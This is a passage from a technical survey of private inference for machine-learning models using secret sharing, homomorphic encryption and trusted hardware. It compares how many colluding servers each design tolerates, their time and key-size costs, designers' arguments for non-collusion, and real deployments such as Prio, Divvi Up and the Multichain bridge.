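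Wang and colleagues do not claim correct answers under full collusion, although the public record suggests they do. They assume an honest client and a third party that follows the protocol. The recovery feature also creates a new way to read the input. Each server holds encrypted copies of all the servers' shares, and the third party holds the keys, so the third party and any one server could together decrypt all the shares, even if every other server is honest. Wang and colleagues allow a client to act as the third party, which removes this risk if the prompt is that client's own.

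*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a framework for auditing a model after it has made a prediction. For example, someone who was refused a loan might ask which training examples influenced the decision. Training, running and auditing the model within one long multi-party computation would be impractical, because the servers would have to maintain secret shares for years and the number of parties would slow the computation down.

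Arc keeps training, inference and auditing separate and links them with receipts. Each client gets a prediction along with a receipt that refers to the exact model and training data used. If the client later asks for an audit, the model holder and the data holders must supply the originals, and the servers check them against the receipt. This stops a company from substituting a fairer model when an audit begins. The consistency check is up to 10,000 times faster and up to a million times more concise than alternatives based on hashing or homomorphic commitments. These figures don't measure the overhead relative to a system without audits.

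Arc assumes that at least one computing party is honest in every phase that uses multi-party computation. If all the servers that run the model on shares collude, they could issue a prediction that the model never made. But if one company runs the model alone on unshared data, Arc requires it to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which protects the client if the company cheats.

### A MAC key that the client chooses

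Letting the client choose the MAC key adds much less overhead, and the servers can't forge a tag even if they pool their key shares. Li and Zhang do this in their two-server system for decision trees, which uses homomorphic secret sharing. The client encrypts its input, and each server computes a share of the result with its own private evaluation key.

The client picks a fresh key for each query, encrypts it, and sends the ciphertext to both servers. For each leaf of the tree, the servers compute shares of the leaf's label and of the label multiplied by the key. The client finds the leaf that applies, combines the shares, and checks that the second number equals the label times the key. A server acting alone can't read the key, so it would have to guess it to get a wrong label past this check.

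This check adds very little running time. For a small heart disease model, the servers took 2.33 seconds with the check and 2.25 seconds without it. For the largest tree, with about two million nodes, they took 43 hours with it and 41 without. The client takes about 0.08 seconds to encrypt the key and a microsecond to do its final check.

Li and Zhang discuss collusion in two places, but they don't claim in either that their own protocol survives full collusion. In the overview of their design, they write that the MAC check is secure against one malicious server, and they leave resistance to collusion for future work. In their discussion of the non-collusion assumption, they write that servers cannot manipulate the output undetected "even if all servers collude", but there they are describing a different approach, in which all the servers take part in a joint zero-knowledge proof, which they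 also leave for future work.

The formal security argument has a gap, however. The definition requires that an adversary "controlling the servers", which could mean both, can't make the client accept a wrong result. The proof assumes that the adversary controls only one, on the grounds that the servers play symmetric roles. Symmetry means it doesn't matter which server is corrupt, but it doesn't cover the case where both are.

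Two colluding servers could easily break the check. If each server evaluates a program on an encrypted value, the difference between their results is the program's output. The servers can run a program that returns its input, so a coalition with both evaluation keys could run it on the client's encrypted MAC key and subtract one result from the other to get the key. In the same way, it could recover the tree and every feature of the client's data that the tree tests.

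Suppose the key is 40 and the correct label is 2, again modulo 101. The coalition wants the client to accept label 3, which needs the tag 40 × 3 = 120, or 19 modulo 101. One server returns 60 for the label and 50 for the tag, and the other returns 63 and 69. The client subtracts to get 3 and 19, confirms that 40 × 3 is 19 modulo 101, and accepts the false label.

A client's key protects the client from colluding servers only if the servers can't decrypt the key together. In Li and Zhang's basic setup, a trusted party creates both evaluation keys, so that party could read everything without either server's help. They note that another encryption scheme removes the need for a trusted party. To protect against full collusion, they suggest combining homomorphic secret sharing with zero-knowledge proofs, and cite the scheme of Choudhuri and colleagues, whose verification works even if all the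 servers are corrupt.

### Correct answers from servers that read the prompt

Kanjalkar and colleagues describe auditability as a form of "graceful degradation". While at most t servers are corrupt, the input stays private and the answer is correct. If more than t are corrupt, anyone can still check the answer, but the input is no longer private and the servers may refuse to answer.

The table shows how many servers can collude before each guarantee fails.

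| Design | Colluding servers that still can't pass off a false answer | Colluding servers that still can't read the input |
|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | All | All but one |
| Kanjalkar and colleagues | All | Up to t |
| Ozdemir and Boneh, faster version | All | Fewer than half |
| Ozdemir and Boneh, slower version | All | All but one |
| Wang and colleagues | All but one | All but one, if the third party doesn't help them |
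| Lycklama and colleagues, with servers running the model | All but one, or fewer than half in faster versions | All but one, or fewer than half in faster versions |
| Li and Zhang | One of two | One of two |

The commitments and proofs hide the input from people who see only the public record, but not from colluding servers. In the first example above, the servers can pool their shares to recover the 7, then complete the run honestly and pass the audit with 35 and 18.

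The public record may also put the prompt at risk later. Commitment schemes built from lattices or hash functions, unlike the elliptic-curve commitments in the example, usually hide values only from people with limited computing power. If someone broke such a scheme in ten years, anyone who had kept a copy of the record might be able to read the prompt without getting anything from the servers.

Ozdemir and Boneh point out that a verifier can't tell from a proof how many provers made it. The client therefore can't tell whether the servers were separate. One machine that had collected all the shares could produce the same kind of proof, and the client would accept it.

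## Protocols that rely less on non-collusion, and what they cost

A public audit lets anyone catch a false answer, but it doesn't stop colluding servers from reading the prompt. To protect the prompt better, designers have to change who would need to collude, either by requiring more servers to take part or by arranging the computation so that no group of servers can read the prompt without the client's help. Most of the resulting protocols need far more time or traffic than the fastest current systems.

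### Two servers and a dealer

The fastest systems use two semi-honest servers and a dealer who prepares triples and function secret sharing keys in advance. Ma and colleagues timed their system, FuseFSS, against Gupta and colleagues' earlier system, Sigma, with one GPU per server. The table gives the time each system takes once the input has arrived and the size of the keys the dealer supplies for each query.

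| Model and text length | Sigma, time | FuseFSS, time | Sigma, keys | FuseFSS, keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 1.6 s | 1.1 s | 18.1 GB | 13.7 GB |
| GPT-2, 128 tokens | 1.4 s | 1.1 s | 15.3 GB | 11.9 GB |
| GPT-Neo, 128 tokens | 6.3 s | 5.1 s | 81.8 GB | 65.7 GB |
| LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | 10.9 s | 8.9 s | 146 GB | 134 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | 12.5 s | 10.6 s | 175 GB | 160 GB |

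Each row covers one pass through the model, and a language model needs a pass for every new token it generates. A slower network would add to these times. Ma and colleagues project that FuseFSS would take 3.4 seconds for BERT-Base over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a long-distance one.

FuseFSS is faster mainly because its nonlinear steps are more efficient. Earlier systems used a separate hand-written protocol for each nonlinear function, with its own comparisons and keys. FuseFSS gathers all the comparisons a function needs into one batch and uses a single lookup to fetch shares of the coefficients for the right polynomial. On BERT-Base, the nonlinear steps took 56% of Sigma's time and 42% of FuseFSS's.

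Some of the remaining overhead comes from security measures. Padding the keys to a fixed size keeps their size from revealing anything about the masks, but in a test of one GeLU operation it raised the running time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

The keys are a bigger burden than the computation. Xue and colleagues give their size as 17.1 GB for a BERT-Base query of 128 tokens and 256 GB for LLaMA2-7B. At 1 GB per second, sending them would take 17 seconds and more than four minutes respectively. The dealer can send them hours before a query, but then the servers have to store them. Each key works only once, so a thousand LLaMA2-7B queries would need 256 TB of keys.

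Any two of the three organisations can still read the prompt together. FuseFSS protects only the prompt by default, but Ma and colleagues note that their method also works with secret-shared weights. Any two organisations could then recover those weights too.

### More servers

Adding servers can increase the number that must collude to break the protocol's security, but the servers then have to exchange more data. When Zhang and colleagues tested a 2024 protocol for larger groups of servers on VGG16, an image classifier, the protocol ran out of memory.

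Zhang and colleagues' own protocol reduces traffic by packing several secrets into one polynomial. It packs values within one query, which helps even a client with a single photo, whereas the more obvious method of packing several clients' queries together does not. An image classifier slides many small grids of weights, called filters, over the picture. The protocol packs the matching weights from several filters into one polynomial, and the same number of copies of each pixel into another. One multiplication on shares then multiplies the pixel by all of those weights.

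Compared with the 2024 protocol, this protocol reduced total traffic by a factor of up to 6.8 and total running time by a factor of up to 1.8. It protects both the image and the weights, but only against semi-honest servers. Packing also lowers the corruption threshold, which removes some of the protection that the extra servers provided.

### All servers but one

Additive sharing goes further, because the input stays hidden unless every server colludes. In a two-server system, exposing it still takes only two colluders, even if the protocol adds SPDZ's tags to catch a cheating server. It takes more colluders only if there are three or more servers.

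*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measures the overhead of defending against malicious behaviour by running one two-party computation under two protocols, semi2k and spdz2k. Both keep inputs private from one corrupted party, but semi2k assumes that this party follows the protocol, while spdz2k uses tags to catch it if it doesn't. Switching to spdz2k raised the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the traffic from 1.26 to 10.88 TB.

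Song and colleagues measured robustness verification, not inference. Robustness verification tries to prove that no small change to an input would change a classifier's answer. They used a small handwritten-digit classifier with five layers of 256 neurons. Verification works backwards through the network repeatedly, so it takes much more computation than a single prediction. The ratios, 3.2 times the time and 8.7 times the traffic, are therefore a better guide to inference than the totals, though they could also differ.

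The same experiment suggests how much a dealer saves. Song and colleagues' own semi-honest protocol, which uses function secret sharing and a dealer, finished the task in 4.3 seconds with 113 MB of traffic. It was 43 times faster than semi2k, in which the two parties prepare their own triples. The 113 MB probably excludes the dealer's keys. Song and colleagues assume that the dealer colludes with neither party, and suggest replacing it with trusted hardware or a two-party protocol.

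Shark, the two-party system that adds tags to function secret sharing, keeps the dealer, so the dealer and one server can still read everything if they collude. Xue and colleagues modelled a system of this type, rather than testing Shark's own software, and found that one BERT-Base query needs 37.6 GB of keys and other prepared material, 2.2 times as much as without tags. In their model, a query took 43.9 seconds over a local network, including 37.6 seconds to deliver that material.

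Two recent designs aim to use function secret sharing without a dealer. Xue and colleagues describe VeriFSS, which protects against malicious behaviour both when the two parties generate the keys and when they use them. They also describe KORD, in which two chips that have checked each other's identity generate the keys jointly.

MD-ML and MD-SONIC support three or more servers and tolerate malicious behaviour by all but one of them. They need no dealer, so all the servers would have to collude to read the input. According to Wang and colleagues, who designed the helper-assisted system for image classifiers, frameworks of this type are about ten times less efficient than those with weaker security requirements. One reason is that they compute ReLU exactly, which requires converting shared numbers into shared bits and back.

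Wang and colleagues replace ReLU with a polynomial and use a helper to reduce the communication needed to compute it. Suppose the hidden value is 7 and the helper picks the mask 20. The helper gives the servers shares of 20 and of its square, 400, and the servers reveal the masked value, 27, to each other. Since 7 is 27 − 20, its square is 27² − 2 × 27 × 20 + 400, or 49. The servers know 27 and hold shares of 20 and 400, so each can compute its share of 49 without sending anything more. The same method works for higher powers, so the servers need only two rounds of messages, whatever the degree of the polynomial. Computing a polynomial of degree 4 one step at a time would take eight rounds.

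A polynomial approximates ReLU well only over a limited range. The polynomial 0.5x² + 0.5x matches ReLU at −1, 0 and 1, but at 10 it gives 55 instead of 10. Earlier work trained models to keep their activations within the range, but this lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues start from the weights of a trained ReLU model and train the polynomial version to match its outputs, which reduces the loss to 0.5 points. The model owner therefore has to retrain the model before using the system. In their tests, the system ran 2.3 to 6.8 times faster than MD-ML and MD-SONIC on a local network and 1.3 to 5.6 times faster over longer distances.

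The helper also makes collusion much easier. Without a helper, all five servers would have to collude, which would happen 0.001% of the time under the invented one-in-ten figure. With one, the helper and any one server are enough, which would happen 4.1% of the time. Adding servers increases this risk because the helper could collude with any of them. The same coalitions can recover both the input and the weights, which the system is meant to keep secret.

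### The client as a party

If the client runs the protocol with the model's owner, there is no second server for the owner to collude with. These systems usually combine homomorphic encryption with secret sharing. The client encrypts its input with a key that only it holds, and the owner multiplies the encrypted numbers by its unencrypted weights.

The server can't easily compute a function such as ReLU or softmax on encrypted numbers, so it converts them into shares. For example, if the server holds an encryption of 35, it subtracts a random 80 without decrypting anything and sends the result to the client. The client decrypts −45, which is 56 modulo 101. The client's 56 and the server's 80 are now shares that add up to 35 modulo 101. The two parties compute the function together on these shares. The client then encrypts its share of the result and sends it to the server, which adds its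 own share to the ciphertext and continues with the next layer.

This arrangement is slow. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SecDTD*, timed BOLT, a well-known system of this type, on BERT-Base with 128 tokens. A query took 54 minutes on a local network, 89 minutes on a long-distance one and 126 minutes on a simulated mobile connection. They used only two processor threads to compare methods fairly, and estimate that a full machine could answer a 256-token query in about 70 seconds. That seems optimistic, because when Ma and colleagues ran BOLT on their own server's processors, a 128-token query took about five minutes and generated 58 GB of traffic.

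Sending 58 GB over the 100-megabit mobile connection would take 77 of the 126 minutes. In a two-server system, the servers exchange this kind of traffic over fast links, and the client only sends its shares and receives an answer. Mohassel and Zhang cited such demands on clients as one reason for moving the work to outside servers.

Cai and colleagues speed up encrypted inference by dropping the least important half of the tokens at three points in the network, which cuts 128 tokens to 16. In ordinary inference, most of the work comes after the softmax step, so existing methods drop tokens there. In encrypted inference, softmax and the steps before it take up much more of the time, so they score and drop tokens earlier. Queries ran 2.4 to 4.5 times faster on BOLT, and accuracy fell by at most one percentage point on eight standard tests.

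Dropping every token below a fixed score can leak information about the prompt, because the number of tokens kept varies between prompts but is always the same for a given prompt. The server could use that number to recognise a repeated prompt. Cai and colleagues avoid this by always dropping exactly half the tokens. To find the median score, the client and server compare the hidden scores with one chosen at random, then narrow the search. Every token stays in the comparison until the end, so neither party learns which ones have been ruled out.

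Generating text is harder than classifying it because the model has to attend to all the earlier tokens each time it produces a new one. Ordinary systems avoid recomputing the intermediate results for earlier tokens by storing them in a key-value cache. *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoGen, a system in which the server keeps this cache encrypted under the client's key.

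The cache causes a problem because each operation on an encrypted number adds a little noise, and too much noise makes the number impossible to decrypt. When the noise nears the limit, CryptoGen's server hides the cached values behind a random mask and sends them to the client, which removes the noise by decrypting and re-encrypting them. The server then removes the mask. This added less than 1% to the running time in tests with up to 512 tokens.

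CryptoGen took 9.6 seconds to run one of GPT-2's 12 layers with 64 tokens of text, and 65.6 seconds with 512. Generating a new token would therefore take about two minutes with 64 tokens and 13 minutes with 512. BOLT, which has to reprocess the whole text for every new token, would take about 45 minutes with 512. The paper reports an overall advantage of 4.4 to 7.6 times for CryptoGen, but the layer timings imply at most 3.4.

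In these systems, the server can read the prompt only if it gets the client's key or shares, unless the system also uses a dealer. In Song and colleagues' system, the parties are the model's owner and the client, and the dealer and the model's owner could together recover the client's input.

The weights stay hidden from a client that follows the protocol. A malicious client could try to steal them by adding errors, as described earlier, and neither Cai and colleagues' protocol nor CryptoGen defends against malicious behaviour.

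### One server and an encrypted prompt

With fully homomorphic encryption, the client sends an encrypted prompt, and the server runs the whole model on it without further help from the client. The server returns an encrypted answer that only the client can decrypt.

With no client to help, the server has to remove the noise itself through a process called bootstrapping. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a fully refreshed ciphertext can go through 13 multiplications in a row before it needs this. Bootstrapping takes 59% of the time on a graphics processor and 75% on ordinary processors. Yu and colleagues save time by searching for the best places in the network to bootstrap.

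Cachemir also uses each ciphertext more efficiently. One ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, but Llama-3-8B represents a new token with only 4,096, so a simple design would leave most of the space empty. Cachemir fills the space with interleaved copies of the token's numbers, so each encrypted operation does more useful computation. On ordinary processors, this cut the time to multiply a token by a weight matrix from 26.5 to 1.3 seconds.

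Cachemir takes about 97 seconds per token with Llama-3-8B on one graphics processor, as the sequence grows from a 64-token prompt to 512 tokens. Yu and colleagues estimated this by timing the parts separately, not by running the whole system. At that speed, a 100-token answer would take about 2.7 hours. On ordinary processors, a single token would take more than four hours, which is 49 to 67 times faster than the earlier systems MOAI and THOR. The server replaces functions such as softmax with polynomials, which barely affected the quality of the model's output in two tests.

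The gap between this and a two-server system depends on whether the time to deliver keys is included. FuseFSS needs 10.6 seconds for a 64-token pass through the similar LLaMA-3.1-8B, but it also needs 160 GB of keys, which would take 160 seconds to deliver at 1 GB per second. A client who could not receive the keys in advance might get a token faster from the single server. The comparison is rough because the text lengths and hardware differ.

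No coalition of servers can read the prompt, because none of them has the key. But the encryption relies on lattice problems being hard to solve. If someone found a way to solve them, a server could read any encrypted prompts it had kept.

The server holds the weights in the clear and hides them only from the client. This suits a company that runs its own model on its own machines. If it rents the machines, the cloud provider can read the weights. Encrypting the weights under a second key would hide them, but it would bring back the risk of collusion. Sperling and Kulkarni described an attack on the weights that relies on such collusion.

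Yu and colleagues assume that the server is semi-honest, so a dishonest server could run a model that needs less computation without the client noticing. To rule this out, the server would have to prove that it did the encrypted computation correctly, and such proofs are already slow for unencrypted models.

### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can replace the dealer with little loss of speed. A processor can include a protected module whose contents are hidden from the machine's owner. The module can also use a key installed by the manufacturer to prove to others which program it is running, which is called attestation.

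Xue and colleagues describe VIGOR-DFA, a system of two servers, each with one such module beside its graphics processor. The modules check each other's attestation and agree on a secret key. Each then generates its own half of the function secret sharing keys when it needs them and uses them immediately, so the servers don't have to store the keys or receive them from a dealer.

Attestation does not show that the rest of the server is honest. The server's owner could alter the results from the graphics processor, replay old random numbers, or swap data after the module has checked it. The module therefore locks the exact data it receives before choosing the random numbers for a MAC check, and releases no output until the check passes. It also keeps a ledger so that it never uses the same random material twice.

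Xue and colleagues estimate that a BERT-Base query would take 3.8 seconds, compared with 43.9 seconds for the dealer-based system with tags. Most of the gain comes from not delivering keys. An earlier version without protection against malicious behaviour took 1.4 seconds. They based the 3.8-second estimate on a performance model calibrated on the earlier design, not on timing a finished chip. Running the nonlinear steps directly inside the modules, without function secret sharing, would take almost the same time.

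The two servers can still read the prompt if they collude, because each holds shares of it outside its module. Xue and colleagues assume that an attacker controls at most one server. Either server's owner could even read the prompt without the other's help by breaking open the module in its own building. A manufacturer that issued a false attestation for one server could also help that server's owner read the prompt. The weights have the same protection as the prompt if the model's owner splits them into shares.

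The table compares the time for one BERT-Base query under each arrangement. The tests used different hardware, so only the large differences matter.

| Arrangement | Time | Smallest coalition that reads the prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers and a dealer, semi-honest, including key delivery | 18.8 s | Any two of the three | Xue and colleagues |
| Two servers and a dealer, with tags, including key delivery | 43.9 s | Any two of the three | Xue and colleagues |
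| Two servers with protected modules and tags | 3.8 s | Both servers, or one that breaks open its module | Xue and colleagues |
| Client and one server (BOLT) | About 5 minutes | None without the client | Ma and colleagues |
| One server with homomorphic encryption (THOR) | 10.4 minutes | None without the client | Yu and colleagues |

### Refreshing and deleting shares

Systems that still rely on separate servers can limit what a later leak reveals by deleting their shares or refreshing them as described earlier.

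Two servers can refresh their shares of a whole model with little communication. Each share of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 56 GB at eight bytes per weight, but one server only has to send the other a 16-byte seed, which both use to generate the same 7 billion random numbers. Each server then updates its 56 GB of shares, which takes little work compared with answering queries.

The servers must delete the random numbers and the seed as well as the old shares. In the earlier example, A and B used the random number 25 to change their shares from 60 and 48 to 85 and 23. A thief with A's old share, 60, and B's new share, 23, could recover the secret if they also found the 25, because 23 + 25 gives B's old share, 48. An attacker who is still inside A during the refresh will see the 25, so the refresh protects only against attackers who have left by then.

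Shamir shares can be refreshed too, by adding a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero. Modulo 101, the three shares 47, 87 and 26 lie on the line 7 + 40z. Adding 10z changes them to 57, 6 and 56, and any two of the new shares still give 7, but an old share combined with a new one doesn't. A server that chose the 10 alone could undo the refresh, so each server contributes a random line of its own. In the simplest version, each of three servers sends a number to each of the other two for every weight, which adds up to 336 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model.

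Refreshing doesn't help against anyone who gets both servers' current shares. The only protection for weights is for at least one server to delete its shares when the service ends. For prompts, a server can delete its shares as soon as it has sent the answer, unless it keeps them to reduce the work of processing the next message in a conversation. A secret-shared key-value cache would carry the same risk as the prompt itself.

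Stockpiling keys also creates a risk, because a hacker who copies both servers' unused keys can recover the masks for future queries and would then need only one server's log to read those queries. VIGOR-DFA's modules avoid this by generating keys at the moment of use.

With homomorphic encryption, the client can destroy its secret key after decrypting the answer, which makes the server's copy of the encrypted prompt unreadable unless someone breaks the encryption. Using a new key for every query adds traffic, because the client must also send the server a new set of the public keys used for bootstrapping and other operations each time.

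## How designers justify and organise the separation of parties

Running a model on separate servers is much faster than running it on an encrypted prompt, so most designers use separate servers and give reasons why the operators won't collude. Papers on private inference often give these reasons in only a sentence or two. *P²RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the non-collusion assumption common and widely used, then repeats a list of reasons from *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation* (Seny Kamara, Payman Mohassel and Mariana Raykova, 2011).

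### Simulating each server separately

The usual definition of security has a single adversary who controls all the corrupted parties, so it is meaningless if every party is corrupt. Kamara and colleagues add adversaries who each control one party, see only that party's records, and exchange nothing with each other outside the protocol. A protocol is secure if, for each adversary, a separate simulator can convincingly fake that adversary's record, even to someone who knows the honest parties' outputs. A protocol can then protect an input even if every server is corrupt, as long as a different adversary controls each one.

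The definition compares each fake record with the real one separately, which Kamara and colleagues call partial emulation. Separate simulators can't ensure that their fakes agree. In the worked example, both servers open the masked value 88. Two simulators can each fake one server's record with seven random numbers, but the fakes would show the same masked value with a probability of only 1 in 101. Anyone who compared the fakes would probably notice the mismatch. The definition allows it because it assumes that nobody compares the real records either.

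A malicious server could also collude through the protocol's messages. Server B is supposed to send 98, its share of the masked value, but it could send 48, its share of x, and A could then compute 7. Kamara and colleagues therefore also assume that a malicious server doesn't willingly send another server useful information. Formally, a program given only the receiver's output must be able to imitate the messages between the two servers. Kamara and colleagues warn against making this assumption so strong that it guarantees security by itself. They require it only when the receiver follows the protocol, so a malicious receiver can still try to trick the other server into revealing something, and the protocol must prevent that.

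Earlier cryptographers designed protocols whose messages couldn't carry hidden information between parties, but these protocols needed a trusted mediator or physical tools such as ballot boxes and sealed envelopes. Kamara and colleagues describe parties that don't want to collude or can't. They leave it to whoever deploys the system to find such parties, and don't try to prevent collusion themselves.

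### The reasons designers give

According to Kamara and colleagues, collusion may be physically infeasible or too expensive, the law may prevent it, or the parties may have conflicting interests. Separate attackers may also be unable to coordinate, for example if malware infects one server while a dedicated attacker breaks into another.

Some designers argued that a single cloud server helping several data owners compute together has little incentive to collude with any of them. Ming and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two outside servers that jointly hold everyone's data. Neither server has its own data at stake, so any conflict of interest has to come from the operators' other business.

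Ming and colleagues also give two products as examples. They say Signal's system for recovering account secrets uses protected hardware from different platforms to avoid depending on one manufacturer. Coinbase's wallet service splits the work between its own server and the user's device. Neither example shows that two outside companies won't collude. Using hardware from different makers doesn't separate the people who operate the machines, and users have no reason to collude against themselves.

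These reasons also don't cover the dealer. *P²RAG* needs a dealer to prepare its random numbers, and Ming and colleagues suggest that the owner of the document collection could do this. The owner and either server could then together recover the list of numbers that represents the query's meaning. A company might well want to know what people search for in its documents. Ming and colleagues rule out this collusion by assuming that data owners are honest.

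Pooling shares takes so little traffic that communication is a weak barrier to collusion. It is harder to find a willing partner and keep the arrangement secret.

Commercial rivalry could make it hard to find a partner for collusion. *Pura* (2025) describes a face-recognition system in which two competing cloud companies each hold part of a decryption key. A company that shared its part would give a competitor evidence against it, so *Pura* concludes that collusion is "unrealistic". This risk is a good reason not to propose collusion, but it matters less once both companies have agreed, because neither can expose the other without exposing itself. Rival companies also collude when both profit, which is why competition law bans price-fixing. The risk to a company may also not deter an employee who sells its records.

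In *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025) expect that any evidence of misbehaviour would damage a large cloud company's reputation enough to cost it more than the stolen data is worth. This deterrent depends on how likely the evidence is to come out. If the data were worth $1 million to a company and exposure would cost it $1 billion (both figures are invented), collusion would still be profitable on average if the chance of exposure were below one in a thousand. Jagielski and colleagues designed their hard-to-detect attacks on training to counter the same argument.

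### Do colluders always leave traces?

*An Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Architecture for Cross-Institutional Collaborative RAG* goes further and claims that collusion "inevitably leaves severe digital footprints", such as records of unusual communication. Its system, FedRAG, lets hospitals or banks answer questions from each other's documents without revealing those documents to one another. FedRAG scrambles the model's internal numbers with secret matrices instead of using secret sharing, but it also assumes that the parties do not collude. The participants are bound by commercial contracts and by privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR and the US health-records law HIPAA. The paper argues that they will therefore avoid anything likely to leave traces for an auditor to find, and that each colluder would risk being reported by the other.

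Any such traces would mostly be in the colluders' own records, which the data owner can't see. As the section on pooled shares explained, colluders can also follow the protocol perfectly, so the data owner sees nothing unusual during the run. In FedRAG, the secret that a colluder passes on could be small enough to email. A scrambling matrix for an attention head of 128 numbers, the size used in some Llama models, takes up about 32 kB at 16-bit precision. FedRAG's threat model also allows participants to log the numbers they receive, so finding those logs would not give an auditor proof of collusion.

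Audits and legal duties still make collusion riskier for a hospital than for an anonymous operator. But FedRAG assumes that no two institutions collude, and a large consortium has many possible pairs. Ten institutions, for example, form 45. If each institution independently had a one-in-ten chance of being willing to collude, as in the earlier invented example, there would be about a 26% chance that at least two were willing.

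### Clouds that don't know about each other

Two companies can't easily collude if neither knows that the other is involved. Li and Zhang make this point about their decision-tree system, whose servers never communicate. The model's owner could rent one server from Amazon and one from Microsoft without telling either about the other. Li and Zhang say this significantly reduces the risk of collusion, but accept that two-server privacy still requires the non-collusion assumption.

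Hiding the cloud operators from each other works only for protocols with no traffic between the servers. In most secret-shared inference, the servers exchange large amounts of data, so each operator can see where the other's machine is.

The arrangement also gives the model's owner a lot of power. If the owner rents both servers in its own name, it can log in to both, copy the two secret keys, and decrypt the client's medical or financial details without either cloud company doing anything wrong. The client would then be protected from Amazon and Microsoft but not from the model's owner.

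In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) give the example of an app that backs up users' secret keys. The developer splits each key between machines on several clouds but administers all of them, so an attacker who steals the developer's login details can collect every share of every key. The researchers recommend giving control of the servers to different organisations that use different clouds and different hardware, ideally in different places. They write that this approximates independence well but requires slow and expensive coordination.

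### How separate servers fail together

Adding servers does little to protect against an event that exposes all of them at once. If each of five servers independently had a one-in-ten chance of colluding, all five would collude only 0.001% of the time. But a 1% chance that someone gains control of an administrator account covering all five would raise the total risk to about 1%, and adding more servers under the same account wouldn't lower it below that.

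Even if each party has its own account, a shared cloud can let one malicious employee of the cloud company read the memory of every server. Liu and colleagues note that some industry deployments put all the parties under one administrator, and some academic designs put them in one datacentre. They argue that such systems do not truly distribute trust. If everyone trusts the cloud company anyway, it could run the whole computation in a "clean room", a service that combines several customers' data under agreed rules, without multi-party computation.

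A shared software supplier is another weak point, because it can change what every server does. *Synopsis* describes a system for studying private messages in which one organisation controls all the code and its subsidiaries own the servers. If the subsidiaries worked together, they could change the code and regain access to the text of future messages. The code is open source, but the people who donate their messages aren't expected to review it. The designers still include checks against malicious servers, because these give at least one party a warning if something goes wrong.

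In private inference, the supplier of the client's app is in an even stronger position. It could release an update that copies the prompt before the app splits it into shares, which would expose the prompt even if the servers were honest and fully independent.

Separate operators may also run the same program and so share its bugs. Dauterman and colleagues point out that checking which code each server runs doesn't protect against a flaw in that code. Operators would need different implementations, or a mathematical proof that the code is correct. Shared hardware creates a similar risk, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one type of processor can use it against every server that uses that type.

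Mergers and court orders can also bring all the shares together, even if the parties never agree to collude. Liu and colleagues note that servers in the same country may be exposed to the same political authority. Putting them in different countries avoids this but usually slows the computation.

### The Multichain bridge

Multichain ran a bridge, a service that moved value between blockchains by locking a customer's coins on one and issuing equivalent tokens on another. Its servers used multi-party computation to sign transactions, so in principle no single server could move the locked coins. According to the Fantom Foundation, a customer, Multichain promised in its user agreement that the servers were "incapable of one-person control".

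In 2023, Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, and took his computers, phones and hardware wallets. Multichain then said his personal cloud account controlled the servers, according to The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China*. The people who normally signed transactions had lost access, so the project couldn't fix its technical problems. A researcher at the security firm BlockSec told DL News that Zhaojun alone managed all the keys.

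On 7 July 2023, someone moved assets worth more than $127 million out of the bridge. Fantom sued, arguing that this was possible because the chief executive had ultimate control. The defendants took no part in the case, and Fantom won a default judgment. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the Singapore High Court set out the facts mainly as Fantom asserted them and made no finding on whether its allegations were true. The court awarded Fantom about $2.19 million, most of it for a separate transfer of 4.175 million coins that Multichain hadn't returned.

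The published accounts don't establish who took the assets, but Multichain's own description of its servers shows that splitting the key gave little protection. Whoever controlled the cloud account could reach every server, whatever the signing threshold. This arrangement also made the service unreliable, because losing access to one person's account locked out the other staff.

### Who runs the servers in real deployments

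The clearest examples of separate operators come from telemetry, the statistics that software makers collect about how people use their products. Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, splits each user's measurement into shares held by two servers. The servers add up their shares from many users and reveal only the total. For Firefox statistics, Mozilla runs one server and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind the web-certificate service Let's Encrypt, runs the other.

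Jones and Geoghegan (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, report that the ISRG's Divvi Up service has handled more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years, including more than 450 million in some weeks. They say the hardest obstacle to such systems was finding an independent organisation to run the second server. Divvi Up solves this by running one of the two servers for any software maker that runs the other.

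The ISRG is separate from its customers, but this arrangement concentrates responsibility in the ISRG, which holds one of the two shares for every customer's users. A hacker who broke into its systems would need only the matching shares from a customer to recover the data of that customer's users. The ISRG's software is open source and follows a public draft standard, so other organisations could offer the same service with their own programs.

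The ISRG had already run one of the two servers for a system that measured how well Apple and Google's COVID-19 exposure notifications worked, and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other. Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, explains that the project put one server on Amazon's cloud and one on Google's so that nobody could reassemble the shares. The two clouds still had to pass data to each other, and a program on Amazon's needed four credential exchanges to read a file on Google's. A mistake in setting up any of the accounts involved could have opened a security hole.

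The phones never contacted the two servers directly, so they relied on a certificate authority controlled by Apple to confirm the servers' encryption keys. This added another shared point of trust, because the authority could in principle approve its own keys for both servers and decrypt any shares it intercepted. In Divvi Up's newer design, each client gets the keys directly from the servers.

The table compares these systems with others that Dauterman and colleagues surveyed, and with Multichain.

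| System | Who runs the parties | Who controls all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox telemetry | Mozilla and the ISRG | Nobody |
| COVID-19 exposure statistics | The ISRG and the US National Institutes of Health | Nobody |
| Meta's advertising measurement | Meta and the advertiser | Nobody |
| Cryptocurrency custody firms in the survey | One company | That company |
| Multichain | Multichain | The chief executive, through his cloud account |

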